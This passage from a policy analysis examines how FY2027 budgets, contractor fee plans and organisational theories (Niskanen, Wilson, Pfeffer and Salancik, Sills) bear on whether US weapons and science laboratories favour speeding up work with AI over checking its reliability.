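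Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and appear eager to act on AI, but how they will act is unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The proposal has no named sponsor, so it has no obvious route into law.

### A mission or a set of tasks?

Stockpile stewardship became a mission because the law required an annual judgement that only the laboratories could give. The laboratories' AI work has no such legal requirement so far. The table shows who pays for this work and what happens to the results.

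| Work | Main sponsor | Who has to act on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Testing commercial models for nuclear danger | NNSA's counterterrorism programme | Nobody; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| Checking AI used in weapons work | The weapons programmes that use it | Designers and, in the end, laboratory directors |
| Testing AI for energy systems | DOE's energy cybersecurity office | Nobody; companies choose whether to use the testbed |

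Testing commercial AI models for nuclear risks comes closest to being a mission for the laboratories. It has a sponsor, it uses knowledge that is very hard to find elsewhere, and companies release new models often enough to provide steady work. But a company can release a model without NNSA's approval, and no laboratory director has to sign a letter about it. NNSA also treats the work as part of counterterrorism, so it has to compete for money with bomb disposal and nuclear forensics.

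The sums are also small by the laboratories' standards. Even if Congress granted the full $200.1 million for Nuclear Threat Science and the three weapons laboratories spent all of it on AI testing, it would equal less than 2 percent of their combined costs in fiscal 2025. The real share must be much lower, since the programme has many other duties and supports five laboratories.

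## Is AI needed for the laboratories' survival?

A laboratory would need AI to survive if its other work no longer paid for enough of its staff and buildings, and money for AI could fill the gap. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are far from that position. The Trump administration asked Congress to raise their DOE funding by more than a quarter for fiscal 2027, and all of the net increase would go to nuclear weapons. Most of the science laboratories have a stronger reason to look to AI, because the administration proposed cutting their funding. Scientists at the weapons laboratories who don't work on weapons also have a stronger reason.

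### A weapons budget with little AI in it

The administration requested $27.4 billion for Weapons Activities, 35 percent more than Congress appropriated for 2026. That comparison leaves out the 2025 reconciliation act, which gave NNSA another $3.885 billion. If all of that money counts towards 2026, the increase is about 13 percent. Neither figure is quite right, because NNSA can spend the act's money over several years. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities* budget volume, for example, includes plans to spend some of the remainder on a cruise missile warhead in 2027.

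Much of the increase is for production. DOE wants to run seven warhead programmes at once and to be able to make 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. Building a plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina would cost $1.95 billion in 2027 alone.

AI accounts for $161.6 million of the Weapons Activities request, or about 0.6 percent. The dollar figure comes from the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts*, which adds up spending on subjects that several offices share. Without the AI money, the request would still increase Weapons Activities by 34 percent. The supercomputing programme of the 1990s was much larger in proportion. DOE's fiscal 1999 request for it was about 11 percent of what the Clinton administration had promised for stockpile stewardship that year.

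Weapons Activities spending on AI would fall from $219.8 million in 2026, but the drop may be an accounting effect. The reconciliation act gave NNSA $115 million for AI, about 3 percent of the agency's total from the act. DOE does not state whether the 2026 figure includes that money. If it does, the ordinary AI budget was about $105 million in 2026 and would rise by more than half. If it doesn't, NNSA had nearly $335 million available for AI in 2026, and the fall would be steeper.

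The request would pay for the second year of the AI for Nuclear Security pilot projects. NNSA plans to extend and validate the tools, put several of them into early production use and buy hardware where needed. Such software costs far less than a plutonium plant, and some of it can run on computers that NNSA bought for simulation. AI might therefore be much more useful to designers than its 0.6 percent share suggests, but that wouldn't mean the laboratories need it to stay open.

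### Which laboratories would gain

The table is based on the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026), which cover money from DOE only.

| Laboratory | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $4.99 billion | $5.13 billion | $6.75 billion | +32% |
| Sandia | $3.56 billion | $3.21 billion | $3.98 billion | +24% |
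| Livermore | $2.81 billion | $2.65 billion | $3.20 billion | +21% |
| Argonne | $0.94 billion | $0.91 billion | $0.75 billion | −17% |
| Oak Ridge | $2.12 billion | $2.21 billion | $1.86 billion | −16% |
| Berkeley | $1.03 billion | $1.03 billion | $0.83 billion | −20% |

Sandia and Livermore had less funding in 2026 than in 2025, so their increases look larger when measured from 2026. Compared with 2025, Sandia would gain 12 percent and Livermore 14 percent.

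About two-thirds of the increase at Los Alamos is for plutonium work, mainly making pits and building the facilities to make them. Livermore would get $84 million to upgrade the National Ignition Facility for larger fusion yields. That is more than half of what NNSA wants for AI across all of Weapons Activities. Sandia would get $137 million towards a new facility for the power sources inside weapons.

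The three laboratories would also depend more heavily on weapons funding. Their Weapons Activities funding would rise by $3.03 billion, while their other DOE funding would fall by about $79 million. The last row of the next table assumes that work for others stays at its 2025 level, and is approximate because it combines budget requests with earlier costs.

| | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
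| Weapons Activities share of DOE funding, 2026 | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Weapons Activities share of DOE funding, 2027 request | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| Share of costs from sponsors outside DOE, 2025 | 7% | 15% | 29% |
| Weapons Activities share of all funding, 2027 | 86% | 78% | 65% |

Work for outside sponsors gives Sandia the best protection against a fall in weapons spending. It brought in about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly nine times the AI request for all of Weapons Activities. Some of these sponsors probably buy AI research from Sandia, but DOE's AI table would not include that research.

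The laboratory figures leave out money that DOE has not yet assigned to a site. DOE lists $3.34 billion of Weapons Activities under its Washington headquarters, compared with $1.79 billion in 2026, and some of this will probably reach the laboratories later. The omission matters particularly for computing. Total funding for NNSA's simulation programme would rise by 5 percent, even though the amount assigned to the three laboratories would fall by 9 percent, to $688 million, because the programme's money at headquarters would more than double, to $212 million.

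### What is in the AI total

DOE requested $1.97 billion for AI across all its offices in 2027, more than twice the 2026 figure. A new office for AI and quantum technology accounts for $1.2 billion of that. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and some sums are inexact because of rounding.

| Part of DOE | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI and quantum office | none | none | 1,200 |
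| Office of Science | 274 | 373 | 370 |
| Weapons Activities | 118 | 220 | 162 |
| Rest of NNSA | 57 | 63 | 63 |
| Energy cybersecurity office | 34 | 26 | 18 |
| Other offices | 286 | 208 | 156 |
| Total | 769 | 889 | 1,969 |
| Total without the new office | 769 | 889 | 769 |

Outside the new office, AI funding would fall by 13 percent. The administration was therefore proposing to concentrate AI money in Washington, while most existing programmes would spend the same or less on AI.

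The new office would buy several AI supercomputers, support the Genesis Mission and help pay to run supercomputers at the laboratories. DOE counted the office's whole budget as AI, although some would go to quantum research and some of the computers' time would presumably go to ordinary simulation. The $1.97 billion figure for AI is therefore probably too high.

Other entries make the total too low. ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk energy research, had $117.5 million for AI in 2025, but its entries for 2026 and 2027 are still "TBD". If ARPA-E is also excluded from 2025, AI funding grew by 36 percent in 2026, rather than the 16 percent calculated from the totals.

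The table is least helpful for finding out how much DOE spends on making AI dependable, because it has no line separating that work from the use of AI. It combines research on AI with purchases of commercial AI tools, so a study of why a neural network fails counts the same way as an office's chatbot subscription.

Two budget lines give a rough upper limit on spending for particular kinds of testing. The energy cybersecurity office, which supports the AI testbed at Livermore, would have $17.8 million for AI, about half what it had in 2025. DOE says funding for the office's AI-FORTS programme would be only slightly lower than in 2025, so most of the cut may fall on the office's other AI work. NNSA's non-proliferation account would have $52.4 million for AI, including a repeatable method for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. The money also covers AI that looks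 for signs of foreign weapons programmes, so if DOE counts all its nuclear testing of commercial models in this account, that testing must cost less than the full amount.

### What Congress did with the request

Both chambers had rejected the new office by late November 2026 but had not agreed on a 2027 budget. A stopgap law was keeping DOE and its laboratories at 2026 funding levels until 11 December, FedScoop reported. The large increases for the weapons laboratories and the cuts to the science laboratories were still proposals.

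The Senate's draft energy and water bill would give DOE $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. In October, Chuck Fleischmann, a Republican congressman from Tennessee, predicted that Congress would pass the energy and water bill before the stopgap funding ran out. If it doesn't, the Democratic majorities that take over in January may have to finish the bill.

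The chambers disagreed over how much to give NNSA, but neither wanted the AI office. AI therefore looks like the less secure source of money, at least in the form the administration proposed. Congress was still willing to fund some AI research, since the Senate draft would cap spending on Genesis rather than end it.

### Could the weapons laboratories do without AI?

The laboratories could survive financially without AI. Under the budget request, AI spending in the Weapons Activities and non-proliferation accounts would equal about 1.5 percent of the three laboratories' DOE funding, even if they received all of it. They have seven warhead programmes to work on, and the law still requires their directors to assess the stockpile every year. They were losing weapons work in the early 1990s, but NNSA is now asking them to do more of it than they have in decades.

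The best argument on the other side is that laboratories plan beyond a single budget. Spending on plutonium plants will eventually peak, and an arms control agreement or a change of president could bring the weapons budget down sooner. A director who remembers the 1990s might want a second mission in place before then. AI would be a sensible choice, because the laboratories already have the computers and data for it. This is a good reason to invest early, but it makes AI a precaution against later cuts, and so far the laboratories' sponsor is not spending much on it.

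Groups within a laboratory can also be at risk when the laboratory itself is not, as Livermore's weapons designers found in the 1990s. Funding for plutonium pits does not pay the people who write simulation codes. Because the simulation programme is growing far more slowly than the overall weapons budget, the code writers have more reason than the plutonium engineers to want an AI programme.

### The science laboratories' position

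Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley would together lose about $713 million under the request. The new AI office would have had $1.2 billion, and about 60 percent of that would have covered the loss. Part of the loss may have been a transfer to the office, because it was supposed to help pay for supercomputers like those at Argonne and Oak Ridge.

AI could also make up a much larger share of these laboratories' funding. If the three received all of the Office of Science's AI money, it would make up about 11 percent of their DOE funding, or about a third if they also received the new office's entire budget. The real shares would be lower, because universities and other laboratories also compete for this money, but AI could plausibly become one of the science laboratories' main lines of work.

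AI is still a poor replacement for what these laboratories would lose. The 12 Genesis awards announced in October were worth $159 million, about the same as the proposed cut to Argonne alone. Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, lead some of the projects, but universities and a company lead others, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. A new supercomputer would also do little for a chemist whose programme had ended.

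AI gives little protection to a field that the administration does not want. The National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, until recently the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, would lose 52 percent of its DOE funding, the steepest cut among DOE's large laboratories. It could not easily replace the lost money with AI work in its own field, because the office that took over renewable energy would cut its AI spending by 70 percent, to $29 million.

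None of the three science laboratories would have to close under the request. Argonne, the smallest, would still have about $750 million. Congress also reversed much of what the administration had proposed for science in 2026, and may do so again. AI is probably these laboratories' best chance to grow, but their survival depends more on Congress continuing to fund ordinary science.

### Environmental scientists at the weapons laboratories

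A small group inside the weapons laboratories may have the most to gain from AI. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia together received about $86 million from the Office of Science in 2026 for biological and environmental research, which includes much of their climate modelling. For 2027, the administration proposed cutting this by 85 percent, to $13 million, and raising the laboratories' funding for computing research from $22 million to $38 million.

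If a scientist costs a laboratory $500,000 a year, including overheads, the lost environmental money would have paid for about 145 people, and the extra computing money would pay for about 32. Even if every new computing job went to a former climate modeller, more than 110 people would have to find other work.

Much of the new computing money may not be for AI either. The Office of Science's computing programme would increase its AI spending by only about $2.5 million nationwide, and its quantum spending by $56 million. Climate modellers would probably find it harder to move into quantum work than into AI, because they know much more about neural networks than about quantum computers.

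AI does offer these scientists one clear advantage, because the administration wants to protect it. The environmental research programme would cut its AI spending by only 3 percent nationally, while most of the field's funding at the weapons laboratories would disappear. Modellers who can present their projects as AI therefore have a strong incentive to do so, though the budget doesn't show how many have.

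The laboratories' environmental scientists could also move into national security work. Under the 2027 request, funding for counterterrorism and counterproliferation at the three laboratories would grow by 29 percent, to $341 million, an increase slightly larger than the environmental cut. These programmes mostly need people who understand weapons and nuclear materials, but they also need programmers and modellers. Work on the weapons codes might suit a climate modeller better, since climate models and weapons codes both calculate how fluids move. For many of the environmental scientists, weapons work would be the easiest move.

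## Do budget and survival incentives predict acceleration over surety?

The weapons laboratories could survive without AI money, but incentives affect an organisation long before it is in danger. Managers look for work that sponsors will pay for, and contractors want good evaluations. The claim is that such incentives will lead the laboratories to put acceleration well ahead of surety. Even if they do, the cause could be something else, such as an order from the president. Social scientists have several theories of what public organisations want, and these make different predictions about what a laboratory would do with a chance to work on AI.

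### A bureau that wants a bigger budget

The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known account of budget incentives in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). His "bureau" is funded by a yearly grant, and its managers cannot keep any surplus. Their pay, staff and standing tend to grow with the budget, so they try to make it as large as they can. The sponsor knows how much it values the work but not what the work costs, so the bureau can offer a whole programme at a single price. The main limit on the bureau is that the grant must cover its costs.

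Suppose a sponsor would pay 20Q − Q² million dollars for Q projects that use AI to speed up weapon design, and the projects cost 8Q + Q² million. Each extra project is worth less to the sponsor than the one before and costs more. Value exceeds cost by the most at 3 projects, which are worth $51 million and cost $33 million. The bureau would rather supply 6, because that is the largest programme whose grant, $84 million, still covers its cost. With curves of this shape, a bureau limited only by its costs supplies twice the number of projects that maximises value minus cost.

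The same bureau could also test AI systems. In the table, testing projects cost as much as design projects, and only the sponsor's willingness to pay changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Work on offer | What the sponsor would pay ($ million) | Projects supplied | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to speed up design | 20Q − Q² | 6 | $84 million |
| AI testing that nobody has to act on | 12Q − Q² | 2 | $20 million |
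| AI testing that the law requires | 24Q − Q² | 8 | $128 million |

Niskanen's model therefore does not by itself predict acceleration. Today, a budget-maximising laboratory would work mostly on acceleration because few sponsors have to buy AI testing, but it would switch to testing if a law required the results.

Niskanen later accepted the criticism that managers care less about the total budget than about the part they can spend as they like. At the weapons laboratories, that part includes laboratory-directed research, which they fund by adding the same percentage to the price of every job. A dollar of AI testing therefore raises as much discretionary money as a dollar of weapon design, so this version of the theory does not predict a preference for acceleration either.

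Niskanen's model fits the laboratories imperfectly. NNSA depends on its contractors for information about costs, as Niskanen assumed a sponsor would. But he also assumed that the bureau was a monopoly, and Los Alamos and Livermore have competed with each other since 1952. Niskanen recommended competition between bureaus as a remedy.

### Autonomy, dependence and new goals

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agency leaders care at least as much about autonomy as about getting more money. He defined autonomy as having a task that is clearly theirs and that no rival disputes. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, though it would have brought more agents and money, partly because he feared that drug dealers would corrupt his staff. Wilson expected leaders to avoid joint ventures, tasks far from the agency's main work, and anything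 that would make enemies.

On this view, the weapons laboratories would adopt AI for weapon design, where their authority is secure. They would also keep testing commercial models for nuclear risks, since nobody else can do it. They would be wary of deciding whether a company may release a model, because a wrong decision would bring blame and a strict one would anger companies whose computers and models they use.

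Wilson also observed that work with measurable results tends to drive out work whose results are hard to measure. This is the most direct theoretical support for the claim. A manager can count the weeks an AI tool saves but can hardly count the design errors that checking the tool prevented.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that outsiders have the most influence over an organisation when they supply something essential that it can't easily get elsewhere. The organisation can comply, look for other suppliers, or try to influence the supplier's decisions.

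By this reasoning, NNSA's wishes should largely determine what the weapons laboratories do with AI. Even Sandia, the most diversified of the three, expected 65.7 percent of its fiscal 2026 funding to come from nuclear weapons work and 25.5 percent from work for others, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2026 Congressional Budget Request* (2025). DOE's science programmes supplied less than 1 percent, so the officials who run them would have little leverage over the laboratory as a whole if they wanted it to study AI safety.

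In *Eternal Hunger*, an undergraduate thesis, Zupo (2025) applies the theory to Livermore, arguing that the laboratory came to equate weapon development with its own survival and learned to influence the policies that paid for it. His main example is New START, the 2010 arms control treaty with Russia. Before the Senate approved it, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the weapons complex, and the three laboratory directors publicly welcomed the plan. The episode resembles the 1995 bargain over the test ban, but it is weak evidence that Livermore controlled the policy. Republican senators had been demanding the money in exchange for their votes, and Zupo omits the formal tests of causation that usually accompany his method.

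In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills studied what happens when an organisation achieves its goal. His case was the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which raised money to fight polio and helped pay for the vaccine that arrived in 1955. Sills expected the foundation to find another purpose because its volunteers valued the organisation itself, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis. A laboratory that followed this pattern would take up AI because its old work was finished, and would choose acceleration or surety depending on which suited its existing staff and machines.

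Peter Westwick's history *The National Labs* (2003), which covers 1947 to 1974, suggests that laboratories diversify even without a crisis. He treats them as a system in which competition for programmes encouraged each laboratory to look for specialities and new fields. They moved into biomedicine, materials and space research while the Cold War still gave the weapons laboratories plenty to do. If diversification was normal even then, a laboratory's move into AI is weak evidence that it fears for its survival.

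### How the theories fit the record

The table scores each theory by how well it explains what the laboratories did.

| Mission | Niskanen: bigger budget | Wilson: autonomy | Pfeffer and Salancik: dependence | Sills: new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile stewardship | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly |
| Industrial partnerships | Fits | Partly | Fits | Misses |
| Climate | Partly | Fits | Fits | Misses |
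| Computing | Fits | Partly | Fits | Partly |
| AI so far | Partly | Fits | Fits | Misses |

Niskanen's theory best fits industrial partnerships and computing. Research managers dropped the partnerships once these no longer added to their budgets. About 40 percent of the laboratories' supercomputer capacity went unused in the late 1990s, which looks like the oversupply he predicted, although the laboratories did need faster machines. The theory fits AI less well, because a director who wanted the largest possible budget would concentrate on plutonium. AI makes up well under 1 percent of NNSA's weapons budget request.

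The laboratories' rush into partnerships with hundreds of companies does not fit Wilson's theory, but their later withdrawal does. In 1997, after the laboratories had spent several years looking for new work, DOE officials reported in Issues in Science and Technology that nearly 80 percent of research at the nine large laboratories was still in national security and science. The weapons laboratories' climate research also fits the theory, because they chose parts of the subject that few others were working on. The exascale project fits less well, because it was a very large joint venture.

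Dependence on sponsors explains every row, which is a reason for caution. The claim that laboratories follow the money is hard to contradict when we already know where the money went. It is a prediction only if we first establish what the sponsor wants. A recent change in Los Alamos National Laboratory's goals comes close to a test. In fiscal 2024 the laboratory listed both AI and climate among its critical outcomes. Its *Lab Agenda* for fiscal 2026 has five institutional goals, including one called "AI Reasoning", and none is about climate. The change matches the new administration's priorities, and nothing in climate science would explain it.

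Sills's theory is the least useful here because the laboratories' original goal, a nuclear arsenal that works, never went away. Stewardship changed how they pursued it. His theory applies better to the people who built exascale software, whose project did finish.

### When surety pays

Stewardship deserves more weight than the other cases because it was the largest and because a design team's survival was at stake when it began. It suggests that survival incentives do not always favour acceleration, since the laboratories based their future on a programme devoted to checking old weapons. They did so because a president, and later the law, required their evidence.

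Bad news about the weapons also helped the programme. When Los Alamos found a crack in an explosive or worried about old plutonium, it could argue for more experiments and better computers. The cause was usually age, so the laboratory could report the problem without admitting a mistake.

Using AI in weapon design creates the opposite incentive. If Livermore's reviewers find that a neural network gives unreliable results for a warhead component, their colleagues may lose months of work and miss a delivery date. The fault is Livermore's own, and the warhead programme may not provide extra money to fix it. A reviewer might still report the problem, as weapons scientists have often done, but doing so could cause problems for the programme that pays for the review.

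Testing commercial models is closer to stewardship, because any fault is in someone else's product. NNSA can use an alarming result to argue for a larger counterterrorism budget, as it did when it asked for more analysts for 2027. But developers can release a model even if a laboratory has doubts about it, so the results are worth less to a sponsor than a stockpile assessment.

Stewardship also operated on a larger scale than chatbot testing does. It supported giant lasers and x-ray machines as well as careful inspection, and weapons physicists wanted those machines for their own research. A group that tests chatbots needs secure rooms and a few dozen experts, and a new law could make this work permanent without making it large. Checking the AI used in weapon design could grow much more, since engineers need full simulations and sometimes new experiments to find out where a network is wrong.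 Laboratories that want large machines therefore have some reason to want that kind of surety.

### What the contracts reward

NNSA also creates incentives through its contracts. Each year it gives every laboratory contractor a plan with six goals. Officials grade each goal after the year ends, and part of the contractor's fee depends on the grades. The fiscal 2025 grades appear in NNSA's *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Los Alamos, *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Livermore, and *National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Sandia.

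| Fiscal 2025 | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee at risk | $28.5 million | $51.1 million | $10.7 million |
| Share for nuclear weapons | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| Share for global nuclear security | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share for science and technology | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Share for operations, including safety and security | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Share for construction | 15% | 10% | 10% |
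| Share for leadership | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Fee earned | 89% | 91% | 92% |
| Fee at risk as a share of laboratory costs | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These sums are small beside the laboratories' budgets, and the money goes to the company, so the fee probably influences executives more than scientists. The fee also varies less than "at risk" suggests. From fiscal 2006 to 2012, Sandia's contractor never earned less than 77.5 percent of its possible fee, according to NNSA's *Sandia National Laboratories* contract page. In 2008, its worst year, it fell about $2 million short of the maximum.

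Keeping the contract matters far more. In its evaluation of Livermore's contractor, NNSA lists the extension of the company's contract without competition among the company's leadership achievements. The extension helped NNSA spread out future competitions, but it was plainly also worth a great deal to the company.

#### How AI enters the plans

Sandia's plan for fiscal 2025 had no objective that mentioned AI. In Livermore's plan for fiscal 2026, NNSA asks the contractor to develop important technologies, including "the exploration, expansion, and implementation of artificial intelligence applications". This request is part of one of three objectives under the science and technology goal, which is worth about $6.0 million of the $59.8 million at risk. NNSA grades the objectives together and sets no separate amount for AI. If the three counted equally, the objective that covers AI, industrial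 partnerships and public access to research would be worth about $2 million.

None of the plan's objectives requires Livermore to test whether AI is safe or dependable. The closest is a requirement for good "software quality", which could include the software in AI tools. DOE's enforcement office had found deficiencies in Livermore's quality assurance, and NNSA reported in the 2025 evaluation that the contractor had made significant progress on old problems, including software. Rules for ordinary code would not cover many of the ways a neural network can fail.

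The officials who wrote the 2025 evaluations mostly praised the laboratories for using AI:

- At Livermore, machine learning was screening possible binders for high explosives, and an AI tool was helping to plan buildings.
- Los Alamos had spread AI across all its organisations and moved its Venado supercomputer to classified work.
- Sandia's leaders had used AI to speed up the laboratory's missions and its office work.

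The evaluations contain one clear example of credit for AI surety. Under the global nuclear security goal, NNSA wrote that Livermore's experts helped to shape a method that "has transformed NNSA's understanding of AI-related risks". In the same sentence, NNSA praised them for finding ways for the government to adopt large language models. Livermore's contractor earned 95 percent of its fee for that goal, so it was not punished for the work. NNSA blacked out large parts of Sandia's evaluation, including most of the weapons section, so other examples may be hidden there.

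#### Speed earns praise, and accidents bring penalties

Livermore's 2026 plan has eight "key outcomes", each with a deadline. Two are about nuclear safety and none is about AI. The two safety outcomes require Livermore to help Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, prepare safety documents for the W80-4 by May and June 2026. NNSA evidently can set deadlines for surety work when production cannot start without it.

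The evaluation of Los Alamos offers moderate evidence that NNSA values production more than data. NNSA praised the contractor, Triad, for helping to finish the first B61-13 bomb a year early and for delivering the first approved pit for the W87-1 almost three months early. Triad carried out only five of its ten planned implosion experiments at DARHT, the x-ray machine, partly because it had not adequately supported the facilities that make the test objects. It still earned 90 percent of its fee for weapons work. The evidence is only moderate because NNSA had decided that some of the postponed work was less urgent.

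Safety problems also cost Triad little. NNSA described electrical shocks, radioactive contamination and repeated failures to follow procedures at the plutonium facility, but it gave Triad 85 percent of the fee for operations, which covers everything from safety to legal work. Triad lost about $640,000 of that fee, compared with over $1 million for delays and overspending on construction.

A serious accident would cost much more. Under Livermore's 2026 plan, NNSA can limit a contractor's overall rating after a significant safety or security event. It has used such powers before. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository, and the lab's contractor at the time lost most of its possible fee for the year. A notice listed on NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* contract page also cut the company's fixed fee and took back a contract extension it had already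 earned. NNSA replaced the company in 2018.

Penalties of this kind work when people can see the failure. A burst drum sets off radiation alarms, but a flawed AI prediction about an old warhead could go unnoticed for decades because nobody will detonate the warhead to check it. Contractors therefore have less reason to fear AI errors in weapon design than accidents in a plutonium plant, even if the errors matter as much.

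The laboratories have some influence over the plans, so the pressure does not come purely from outside. Berkeley Lab (2026) describes how its divisions and leaders worked with the University of California and DOE to propose the outcomes on which DOE would judge it in fiscal 2027. At the weapons laboratories, NNSA prefers to agree on changes to a plan with the contractor, although it alone decides the fee. If a plan omits AI surety, the laboratory may not have asked for it.

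### Other explanations

#### Presidential orders

The simplest alternative is that the laboratories do what the president tells them. NNSA's request for AI proposals under Genesis, copied by the contract-tracking site HigherGov (2025), states the aim of improving "nuclear weapons development timelines". In a February 2026 memo, David Beck, who runs NNSA's weapons programmes, set new objectives for the complex, including changes to reach a capacity of 100 pits by the end of 2028, according to *NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity* (Salem, 2026). The memo, as quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group (2026), also directs officials to review all major production projects by May and "remove needless regulatory constraints". A laboratory under orders like these would speed up its work whether or not it worried about survival.

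The change from FASST to Genesis strengthens this explanation. The laboratories' skills and need for money were much the same in 2025 as in 2024, but the president had changed, and the plan no longer included the requirement to study AI's risks. Budget incentives stayed roughly constant, so they cannot explain why that requirement disappeared.

Budget and survival incentives may explain why the laboratories accepted acceleration over surety. Laboratory staff had spent years asking for most of what both plans contained, so the orders were partly their own idea. This explanation would be weaker if letters or minutes showed that directors fought to keep the safety programme, and stronger if the directors gave it up without complaint once they were sure of getting the computers.

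#### Professional culture

Weapons scientists may also speed up research because they enjoy research. Livermore's physicists were using machine learning on fusion simulations before there was a large AI programme to compete for.

Culture could favour surety too. Sandia's engineers have spent decades proving that weapons will not go off by accident, so if culture mattered most, Sandia should do more to test AI than the two design laboratories. It has projects on AI in energy systems, and its engineers developed an influential scheme for judging simulations. But Livermore also has an AI testbed, and NNSA praised Sandia's leaders for accelerating AI applications. This evidence is too limited to rank the three laboratories.

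#### Rivalry with China

The Genesis order presents AI as a race for technological dominance, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. Officials who accept both claims would want faster weapon design even if every laboratory had a guaranteed budget. Rivalry should also lead to some work on surety, since a rival might steal a model or tamper with its data, but it gives officials less reason to study the mistakes a model makes without outside interference.

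This explanation is hard to separate from budget incentives, because a threat from China is also the best argument for a larger budget. Zupo treats the laboratories as a cause of the new arms race, but it is more plausible that China's build-up created much of the demand and that the laboratories were glad to meet it. The timing fits, since China's arsenal was growing quickly before the US weapons budget made its largest jumps.

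#### A monopoly on secrets

The main exception to the claim is the testing of commercial AI models for nuclear risks. This work survived a change of president, probably because it involves secrets and nobody else has the clearances and knowledge to do it well.

The monopoly protects this kind of surety but does not expand it. The president can ask the laboratories for more tests, fewer tests or none, but has no other supplier.

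### How to isolate a survival motive

Almost every research organisation is using AI to work faster, including companies with plenty of money, so an increase in AI projects at a laboratory does not show that it is trying to survive. To find out whether fear of budget cuts also increases the use of AI, researchers would need to compare laboratories that face different budget threats over the same period.

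Suppose that 10 percent of research proposals at every laboratory involved AI acceleration in 2024, and that by 2027 the share had risen to 40 percent at laboratories that expected large cuts and to 32 percent at laboratories with growing budgets. The share rose by 30 percentage points at the threatened laboratories, but 22 of those points would probably have come without the threat, because the laboratories with growing budgets gained that much too. The threat explains at most the other 8 points, and fewer if the threatened laboratories happened to work in fields where AI was more useful.

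DOE's laboratories offer a rough version of this comparison. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, which faced a proposed cut of about half, received 12 Genesis awards in July 2026 (*NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia, which each have several times its funding and large increases on the way, lead 13 between them. A survival motive would produce this pattern, but many Genesis challenges concern energy, the Rockies laboratory's speciality, and NNSA can fund AI at its own laboratories without these awards. Counting applications instead of awards would better show how hard each laboratory tried.

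Comparing groups within one laboratory would remove some of these differences. At Los Alamos, climate modellers face deep cuts while the plutonium programme is growing, and both have the same director and contractor. If the modellers turned to AI much faster than weapons scientists who use similar codes, the threat to their jobs would be a likely reason. The plutonium engineers would be a poor comparison group because simulation is less useful in their work.

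Laboratory-directed research provides another test, because the laboratories choose it themselves. If sponsors spent 5 percent of their AI money on surety and a laboratory spent 25 percent of its own, the sponsors would be holding surety back. If the laboratory also spent 5 percent, its preferences would be no different from theirs, although managers may choose projects they hope a sponsor will later take over.

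A comparison with Britain could also help. Its Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and maintains warheads, but it has no rival design laboratory and did not go through the same search for civilian missions. If it uses AI in much the same way as Los Alamos and Livermore, their shared work on warheads is a better explanation for that use than American budget politics. Secrecy would make the comparison difficult, but officials with access to both programmes could do it.

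### What would refute the claim

The part of the claim about priorities would be false if the laboratories put at least as much of their AI effort into surety as into acceleration. Staff time would be a better measure of effort than money, because one supercomputer costs more than hundreds of reviewers. Auditors would need to read project descriptions, including classified ones, because many projects involve both surety and acceleration.

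The claim that incentives explain the laboratories' priorities could be wrong even if they put far more effort into acceleration than surety. It would be wrong if laboratories whose survival was threatened made the same choices as secure ones, or if a laboratory's priorities stayed the same when its funding changed sharply. It would also be doubtful if Congress offered steady money for AI surety and the laboratories turned it down or let it lapse. They would then be avoiding surety for some reason other than the budget, perhaps because their scientists found the work dull.

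Decisions that hurt a laboratory's own interests would be the most persuasive evidence against the claim. A laboratory might withdraw an AI tool from a warhead programme because it could not show that the tool was reliable, and miss a deadline as a result. Its director might ask Congress for an independent reviewer with the power to withdraw such tools. A single case could be an exception, but it would be very hard to explain several by budget incentives if the laboratories knew they would lose money.

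If the laboratories accepted money for AI surety, that would not by itself refute the claim, because a laboratory that follows its budget should take up surety once someone pays enough for it. The laboratories accepted money for stewardship in the same way. To learn more, researchers would have to see what the laboratories do when surety requires them to give something up, or when the money for it runs out.
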